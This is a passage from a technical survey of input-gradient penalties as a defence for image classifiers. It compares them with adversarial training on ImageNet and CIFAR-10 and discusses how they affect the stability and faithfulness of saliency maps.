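The usual tests also showed no sign of gradient masking. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding two other kinds of attack lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy was 63.59% under PGD examples transferred from the adversarially trained network and about 54% under PGD on the penalized network itself, so direct attacks were stronger, as expected when gradients are not masked. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

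The gradient penalty also avoided a common failure of one-step adversarial training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same architecture on one-step perturbations, its robustness suddenly collapsed partway through training. At epoch 57, the network still had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack used in training but less than 10% under 100 steps of PGD.

A related experiment trained the network to align the input gradients of likely classes with the edges in the image, without penalizing their size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, so shrinking the gradient is not the only way a penalty on input derivatives can produce substantial robustness.

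### Smooth activations

Earlier researchers had used very similar penalties with less success. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function, and tested this on ResNet-50. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained network with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. The replacement reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned it for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, using the same recipe for all.

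| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by 1 point with adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that the penalty changes discontinuously when a ReLU switches on or off, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it.

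This seems to contradict Etmann's argument that averaging over a batch makes the jumps harmless, but averaging smooths only the penalty's value. The computed derivative still leaves out the effect of units switching.

A smooth approximation to ReLU shows why a larger batch doesn't help. Yu and colleagues use a family of activations that includes

$$\phi_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\alpha a}\right),$$

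which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its second derivative, which carries the effect of switching into the weight gradient, is a bump of height $\alpha/4$ around $a = 0$. The slope always rises from 0 to 1 in total, so the area under the bump is always 1. As $\alpha$ increases, the bump gets taller and narrower. Fewer examples land on it, but each of them contributes more, so the average over many examples stays about the same and only becomes noisier. With an exact ReLU the bump has no width, no example lands on it, and the average drops to zero. A batch of any size gives the same incomplete answer.

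*On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) supports this account in a different problem, where networks are trained to minimize an energy that contains their own input derivatives. It found that automatic differentiation omits the same term in mixed derivatives with respect to inputs and weights. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, removed the faulty solution. The loss surface of a ReLU network was also very rough, so computing the missing term correctly might not have been enough.

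The ResNet-50 experiment doesn't show that gradient penalties are useless with ReLU. All three versions used the same penalty weights, and the ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% suggests that the penalty was too strong for it. A weaker penalty might have raised its accuracy under attack above 6.82%. Finlay and Oberman trained a ReLU ResNet-50 on ImageNet without a similar collapse, although their finite difference responds to kinks within its short step. Hoffman and colleagues also improved the robustness of ReLU networks, using exact derivatives and smaller penalty weights.

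The omitted term grows in proportion to the penalty weight. Ignoring it may therefore do little harm at the smaller penalty weights that suit clean accuracy, but much more at the larger ones needed to match adversarial training. This would reconcile Etmann's view with the 2024 results, but confirming it would require testing each activation function at a range of penalty weights.

The best degree of smoothness for the activation function is also unclear. Under adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues found the highest robust accuracy when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, compared with about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. They ran each setting only once, and their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so the same range may not suit a gradient penalty. A sharper activation would also make the gradient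 of the penalty with respect to the weights noisier.

### Why the penalty falls behind at larger perturbations

In both comparisons with adversarial training, the penalty's disadvantage grew with the size of the perturbation. For the Swin Transformer, it was 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. This is expected, since the first-order expansion approximates the loss well only near the original image.

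Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the cause in the curvature of the loss. On clean validation images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient norm, 0.31, and similar average spectral norms of the loss's Hessian, 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The corresponding averages for the normally trained network were 28.7 and roughly one million.

Along the line from a clean image to an attacked one, curvature rose much faster in the penalized network than in the adversarially trained one, and the gradient and loss rose with it. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher loss very close to the clean image but a lower loss farther out. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to clean examples. Such overfitting is a mild form of the staircase problem, in which a function is flat at the penalized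 points and steeper between them.

Penalizing the gradient at randomly perturbed images barely helped. Ten more epochs of training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4/255 raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%, presumably because random directions are rarely close to the one an attacker would choose. Applying the penalty at adversarial examples, starting from the adversarially trained network, gave 56.49% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.12% from adversarial training alone. But this requires computing an attack at each training step, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

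### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Increasing robustness usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, by an amount that depends on the penalty weight. Hoffman and colleagues found that they could typically double the distance an input had to be moved to fool a network without losing much clean accuracy. The loss grew at higher weights.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the trade-off for the Swin Transformer by fine-tuning it with different penalty weights. They kept the sum of the penalty's coefficient and the ordinary loss's coefficient at 2. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 1.2 to 1.4, and so lowering the other from 0.8 to 0.6, increased robust accuracy by 0.9 points, to 52.48%, and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, to just over 76%. This was the highest robust accuracy at any weight they tried, so a stronger penalty alone could not close the remaining gap of 3.6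 points.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount. The adversarially trained Swin lost 7.0 points and the penalized one lost 6.4. *VanillaBench* (2026), a survey of models on RobustBench, found that robust ImageNet models were 8.5 to 20 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the penalty with a poor adversarial training baseline. A ResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. RobustBench lists a network of the same type from 2020, trained with a fast form of adversarial training, that did better than either on both measures, with 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy. The ImageNet result is therefore the main evidence for the penalty.

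### Results since 2024

The penalized Swin Transformer still compares well with some adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 for four of these, on 1,000 ImageNet images. A ViT-B/16 (49.7%) and a ResNet-101 (42.2%) scored below the penalized network's 51.58%. A ConvNeXt-L (60.1%) and a Swin-L (62.3%) scored higher, but both have more than twice as many weights. Architecture and size evidently matter at least as much as the choice between the penalty and adversarial training.

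Adversarial training still produces the most robust networks. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for a Swin-L with MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the leading RobustBench entry in April 2026 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was a very large network, adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

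Older methods based on input derivatives had widely different robust accuracies on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard when they were later tested with AutoAttack. The local-linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues reached 52.84%, and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 38.50%. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which trains the Jacobian to resemble a natural image instead of making it small, reached 0.26%.

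Recent variants penalize other properties of the derivative. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which corresponds to the most sensitive output. This improved a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both on clean images and under one-step and PGD attacks. These attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. Updating the penalty only once every few training steps kept most of the benefit with almost no extra computation.

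*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) trains networks so that the loss gradient points in the same direction as the input, and applies the same alignment in later layers. Perturbations perpendicular to the input then leave the loss unchanged to first order. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports accuracies up to 24.7 points higher than with adversarial training under the one-step attack, and up to 15.2 points higher under an adaptive version of PGD.

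These figures warrant caution. Lin and colleagues attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly, and they reported each attack separately instead of counting an image as lost if any attack succeeded. The advantage was also larger under the weaker attack, which can be a sign of masking. The alignment also did not carry over well to new images. In the network with three aligned layers, the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient was about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images. At 0.54, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the input has 84% of the gradient's length.

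*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) raises another concern, that penalizing the average gradient leaves rare, extreme gradients that an attacker can exploit. It reports that the 99th percentile of the gradient norm was nearly four times higher with an input-gradient penalty than with its own layer-by-layer penalty. This agrees with the earlier finding that the largest norm can stay far above the mean.

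*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids computing input derivatives. It uses the pattern of active ReLUs, already known from the forward pass, to find a few directions in which the network is especially sensitive, then penalizes the network's response along them. On MNIST under AutoAttack, this method matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, and three-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2%. Each form of adversarial training did better on perturbations above its respective limit.

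## Effects on the interpretability of input gradients

People also use input gradients to explain a network's predictions, by plotting them as maps of the pixels that matter. A gradient penalty changes the gradients these maps show. There is fairly good evidence that this makes the maps look clearer and more stable, but less evidence that it makes them more accurate about what the network uses.

### Drawing a gradient as a map

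The usual method computes the derivative of one number, often the logit of the predicted class, with respect to each colour channel of each pixel. The largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels sets its brightness in an image called a saliency map. A pixel is bright in the map if a small change to it in the input would change the logit a lot. Some maps keep the signs of the derivatives to show whether brightening an input pixel would raise or lower the logit.

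Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the input gradient as a first-order description of the network near the image, and warns that it can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary. For example, the earlier logit $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1)$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$, so this input would appear dark in a gradient map, even though raising it to 0.02 gives the two classes equal scores.

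The gradient map of an ordinary network usually looks like scattered speckle, partly because the training loss hardly constrains many of the derivatives. In the earlier example with the input $(1, 0)$ and the Jacobian row $(3, 5)$, the 5 adds nothing to the logit because the second pixel is 0, so removing the 5 would not raise the loss. The second pixel is still the brighter one on the map. The gradient for a photograph has thousands of such entries.

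Several methods reduce the noise in a trained network's input-gradient maps. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Ross and Doshi-Velez argue that smoothing may hide the network's real sensitivity to background pixels, which adversarial attacks exploit. They would rather train a network whose raw gradients need no smoothing.

A saliency map can be better because it looks clearer to people, changes less when the image changes slightly, or more accurately reflects what the network uses. A map can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, an edge detector applied to the image would give a clear and fairly stable map that contains no information about the network.

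### Whether people find the results clearer

In a pilot study with 11 people, Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the interpretability of gradient maps indirectly, by attacking three networks and showing people the altered images. The attacks follow a network's gradients towards a chosen wrong class, so if the gradients make sense to people, the altered image should begin to look like that class.

Each person saw 30 altered images that had fooled the network. For each image, they named the two most plausible labels or answered that no label was plausible. The table gives the share of images that people took for the target, and the share of the network's errors that counted as reasonable because people either found the target plausible or could not recognize the image.

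| Network | MNIST: taken for target | MNIST: reasonable error | SVHN: taken for target | SVHN: reasonable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

With the penalty, unreasonable errors fell from 74.0% to 58.2% on MNIST and from 36.7% to 18.5% on SVHN. Neither drop is significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The percentages appear to come from only 50 to 60 judgments per network and dataset (16.4% is 9 out of 55, and 2.0% is 1 out of 50). Counting unrecognizable images as reasonable errors is also lenient, because an error would count as reasonable even if the attack had just ruined the image.

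The written comments support the same conclusion. Everyone who wrote about the MNIST images described a clear difference, and people found several of the penalized network's fakes "actually fairly convincing". But the study used the penalty variant that replaces the correct label with equal weights on all classes, trained the networks for only four epochs, and included no adversarially trained network for comparison.

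Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradient maps only by eye. The penalized networks' maps looked smoother and made more sense to them, while adversarial training seemed to help only slightly. Their one-step adversarial training may explain this gap, since later work with stronger adversarial training found hardly any difference between the two methods.

### Alignment with the edges in the image

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely saliency maps follow image edges, rather than judging the maps by eye. They computed the edge strength at each pixel as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical derivatives of the image. They correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the saliency map and averaged the correlation over 10,000 ImageNet validation images.

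The correlation was about −0.45 for the ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, so its gradients were largest in the flat parts of the image. It was +0.56 for both the penalized and the adversarially trained network. Maps of the loss gradient gave nearly the same figures. The penalized network was never trained on adversarial examples, so the clearer maps do not depend on such training. The two robust networks differed in the green channel, where adversarial training left many extremely small derivatives and the penalty did so to a lesser extent.

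A gradient map that follows edges looks like a drawing of the image, which probably explains much of its appeal. This resemblance does not show that the network uses those edges to classify, since an edge detector's output would look even more like a drawing without using the network at all.

### Why a uniform penalty gives structured gradients

It is not obvious why a penalty that treats all directions alike should produce gradients that look like images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain it by supposing that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. At each image, they split the gradient $g$ into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. The two parts are at right angles, so the penalty splits too:

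$$\lambda\|g\|_2^2 = \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty should remove $g_{\text{off}}$ first, because shrinking it does not raise the ordinary loss. The network uses $g_{\text{on}}$ to distinguish one image from another, so shrinking that part does raise the loss. If images varied only in the first pixel, the gradient $(3, 5)$ would have $25/34$, or 74%, of its squared length off the surface. Changing the 5 to zero would eliminate the off-surface part and leave the useful 3 unchanged.

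They prove that this fraction also equals the share of the network's mean squared response to small random noise that comes from the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface. Having gradients that lie along the surface is therefore the same property as being insensitive to perturbations off it, at least for very small noise.

To test the explanation, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties of many strengths and used an autoencoder to estimate 128 directions along the surface at each image. With little or no penalty, the networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. A moderate penalty reduced sensitivity off the surface and left sensitivity along it roughly unchanged. A stronger penalty reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply. Training on noisy inputs and adversarial training gave the same pattern.

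The clarity of the gradients followed a similar course. Srinivas and colleagues measured it by comparing the gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, would change the image to make it more typical. The similarity rose with the penalty weight, peaked at an intermediate value and then declined. This measure is only a stand-in for human judgment. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that training must remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface.

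### Stability under small changes to the image

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes between predictions that stay the same under small perturbations and attribution maps that stay the same. It notes that earlier work linked these two kinds of robustness through the network's Lipschitz continuity.

A small gradient does not by itself make the map stable. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient from $g$ to about $g + H\delta$. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, so only the gradient's direction matters. If $g = (1, 0)$ and $H\delta = (0, 0.5)$, the perturbation turns the gradient by about 27 degrees. A penalty that halves $g$ but leaves $H$ unchanged makes the map less stable, because the same perturbation then turns the gradient by 45 degrees.

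The relevant measure is therefore curvature relative to the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this as the ratio of the Hessian's spectral norm to the gradient's length. It averaged about 10,000 for the ordinary Swin Transformer, 2.15 for the penalized one and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one. In these networks, the penalty reduced curvature far more than the gradient.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, directly tested the stability of attribution maps. For each image, they searched for a small perturbation that changed the map's direction as much as possible while hardly changing the predicted log-probabilities. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the map keeps its direction and 2 if it reverses. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) from scratch on Imagenette, a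 ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation, from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
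| Smoother activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Their "explicit curvature regularization" is the loss-gradient penalty, since its formula penalizes the squared input gradient of the correct class's log-probability. It gave the highest accuracy and greatly stabilized the ResNet's maps. Training took about four times as long, more than the factor of 2 to 2.5 that other researchers measured.

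A large learning rate did nearly as well without extra computation. Large steps keep gradient descent out of regions where the loss curves sharply as a function of the weights, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under fairly idealized assumptions, that this also lowers curvature with respect to the input. This agrees with Dherin and colleagues' earlier finding that large learning rates keep the Jacobian small. But Mehrpanah and colleagues seem to have tuned the learning rate for every network except the ordinary one, so part of its disadvantage may come from a poor setting. They leave tests on full ImageNet and on pretrained transformers to later work.

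Stability alone is a poor goal. When a smoother activation replaced ReLU after training, the ResNet's maps became perfectly stable, but its accuracy dropped to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

These results also apply only to gradient-based maps. For transformers, people often map the attention weights instead, and larger learning rates made those maps less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to softmax, which can concentrate nearly all the attention on a few image patches that a perturbation can shift. When they replaced softmax attention with unnormalized attention, large learning rates improved stability again.

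### Adding the same function to every logit

A clear and stable map can still misrepresent how the network decides. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a simple argument that logit gradients need not reflect the predictions at all. Add any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit. The softmax probabilities become

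$$\frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c ,$$

so no prediction changes. But the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

The earlier two-class network has logits $z_1 = 2x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$. The table shows the effect of adding $10x_2$ to both, at an input where the first class is correct and has a probability of 0.9.

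| Quantity | Original network | After adding $10x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Gradient of $z_1 - z_2$ | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Loss gradient | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Logit penalty | 5 | 225 |
| Probability penalty | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the original network, the first logit's map shows only the first pixel. After the change, the second pixel is five times as bright as the first, although both networks make the same predictions for every input. The original map is also misleading, because it leaves out the second pixel even though raising $x_2$ lowers the first class's probability. The gradient of the difference between the logits shows this effect correctly in both networks.

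Unlike the loss-gradient and probability penalties, the logit penalty depends on the part common to both logits, so it can remove the ambiguity. Subtracting the average of the two logits from each leaves gradients of $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$ and lowers the penalty from 5 to 2.5. A network with a linear last layer can always do this, by subtracting the average row of the last weight matrix from every row. At a minimum of the objective, the logit gradients at each training example must therefore sum to zero. With two classes, each logit's gradient is then half the gradient of that logit minus the other.

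Weight decay on the last layer also pushes the common part towards zero, since the cross-entropy gradients for that layer's rows sum to zero over the classes. The argument is therefore better evidence that logit maps can mislead than that they usually do. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that they can, using a deliberately altered VGG19 network. Heatmaps based on its logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps based on its probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

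Switching to the loss gradient avoids this problem, but others remain. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ and its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss barely changes but its slope can change by 10. A loss-gradient penalty would discourage such a ripple, at least on average over many training examples. The loss gradient is also close to zero for confident predictions, so random noise left over from training can dominate the map.

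### Whether the map marks the pixels the network uses

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over images of its class. The logit's gradient then points towards more typical images of that class, which may be why it looks meaningful even though it need not explain the prediction.

One study tested the saliency maps of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 by replacing the pixels that each map ranked as least important with the image's mean value. If a map is right, accuracy should hardly fall. The network trained with a gradient penalty lost less accuracy than the ordinary one, but a robust network may tolerate missing pixels better regardless of the quality of its maps. The study therefore also used each network's maps to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the same ordinary network. That network lost less accuracy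 with the penalized network's maps than with its own.

That result supports the penalty, but it also reveals a weakness in the test. If a map computed from one network predicts which pixels a different network doesn't need, it probably identifies pixels that matter little to any classifier, such as plain background. This is useful, but it doesn't explain what a particular network relies on.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether large input gradients mark informative pixels. They made one copy of a dataset that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and another that kept only those with the smallest, then trained a new network on each. If large gradients do mark informative pixels, the network trained on the first copy should be more accurate. On several datasets, gradients from ordinary networks often failed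 this test, while those from adversarially trained networks passed it fairly consistently.

Retraining still shows only which pixels contain information about the class, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image identifies the class. Each image has a digit in its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square pattern in the other half. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the meaningless half feature leakage, because the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

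A gradient always gives the local sensitivity correctly, so the ordinary network's map is accurate in that sense. The network does respond to changes in the meaningless half, perhaps because a stroke there would matter if the digit were in that half. But the map is wrong if it is read as showing which pixels led to this prediction. Robust training changes the network so that the pixels it is sensitive to better match the pixels that led to its prediction. Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training, not gradient penalties, so the same benefit for penalized networks is plausible but unproven.

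The theory by Srinivas and colleagues gives some reason to expect it. They consider an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution of images for each class, and compute the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid k).$$

If the background is independent of the class, it contributes the same amount to every term on the right-hand side and cancels, just as a shift common to all the logits does. Only the pixels that distinguish the classes remain. But if every part of the image carries some information about the class, there is no such background to cancel, and even the ideal classifier's gradient map may highlight the whole image.

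A uniform penalty does not distinguish relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. Ross describes a penalty that applies only to pixels an expert has marked as irrelevant, to discourage a network trained on misleading data from relying on them. If the expert marks every pixel, this becomes an ordinary gradient penalty.

### Whether interpretable gradients cause robustness

Gradient penalties and adversarial training both produce robustness and clearer gradients together, so training for clear gradients might also produce robustness. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to match target saliency maps. Their objective rewards a small angle between the correct logit's gradient and the target map, and penalizes the gradient's length. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from adversarially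 trained networks.

On CIFAR-10 they tuned the methods in the table to similar losses on clean images and attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Smoothed maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Smoothed maps from a robust network, pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
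| Smoothed maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Shuffling the maps separates the effect of the gradient's size from that of its pattern. Matching the gradient to shuffled maps still gave some robustness, presumably because the objective also shrinks the gradient, but matching it to intact maps gave much more. On MNIST, shuffling a larger share of the pixels steadily lowered robustness even though the gradient also became smaller, so size alone cannot explain the result.

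Because the targets come from robust networks, the new network may inherit their robustness without interpretability contributing. Noack and colleagues argue against this by noting that smoothed maps usually worked better than raw ones, and that on MNIST the new network sometimes beat the network that supplied its targets. But smoothing also adds information about how the robust network behaves around each image. Maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, which suggests the robust source is essential.

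The earlier edge experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoids this objection because its targets come from the image alone. Aligning the logit gradients with the edges gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. The gradient's direction itself therefore seems to matter, although the alignment may also have made the gradient smaller.

Two variations failed. In the first, which tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, the similarity was still zero after 27 epochs. The second aligned the saliency map, which discards signs. The map matched the edges after training, but the network was not robust. Its gradient had the right size at each pixel, but the sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next. A saliency map can therefore follow the edges closely even in a network that is easy to attack.
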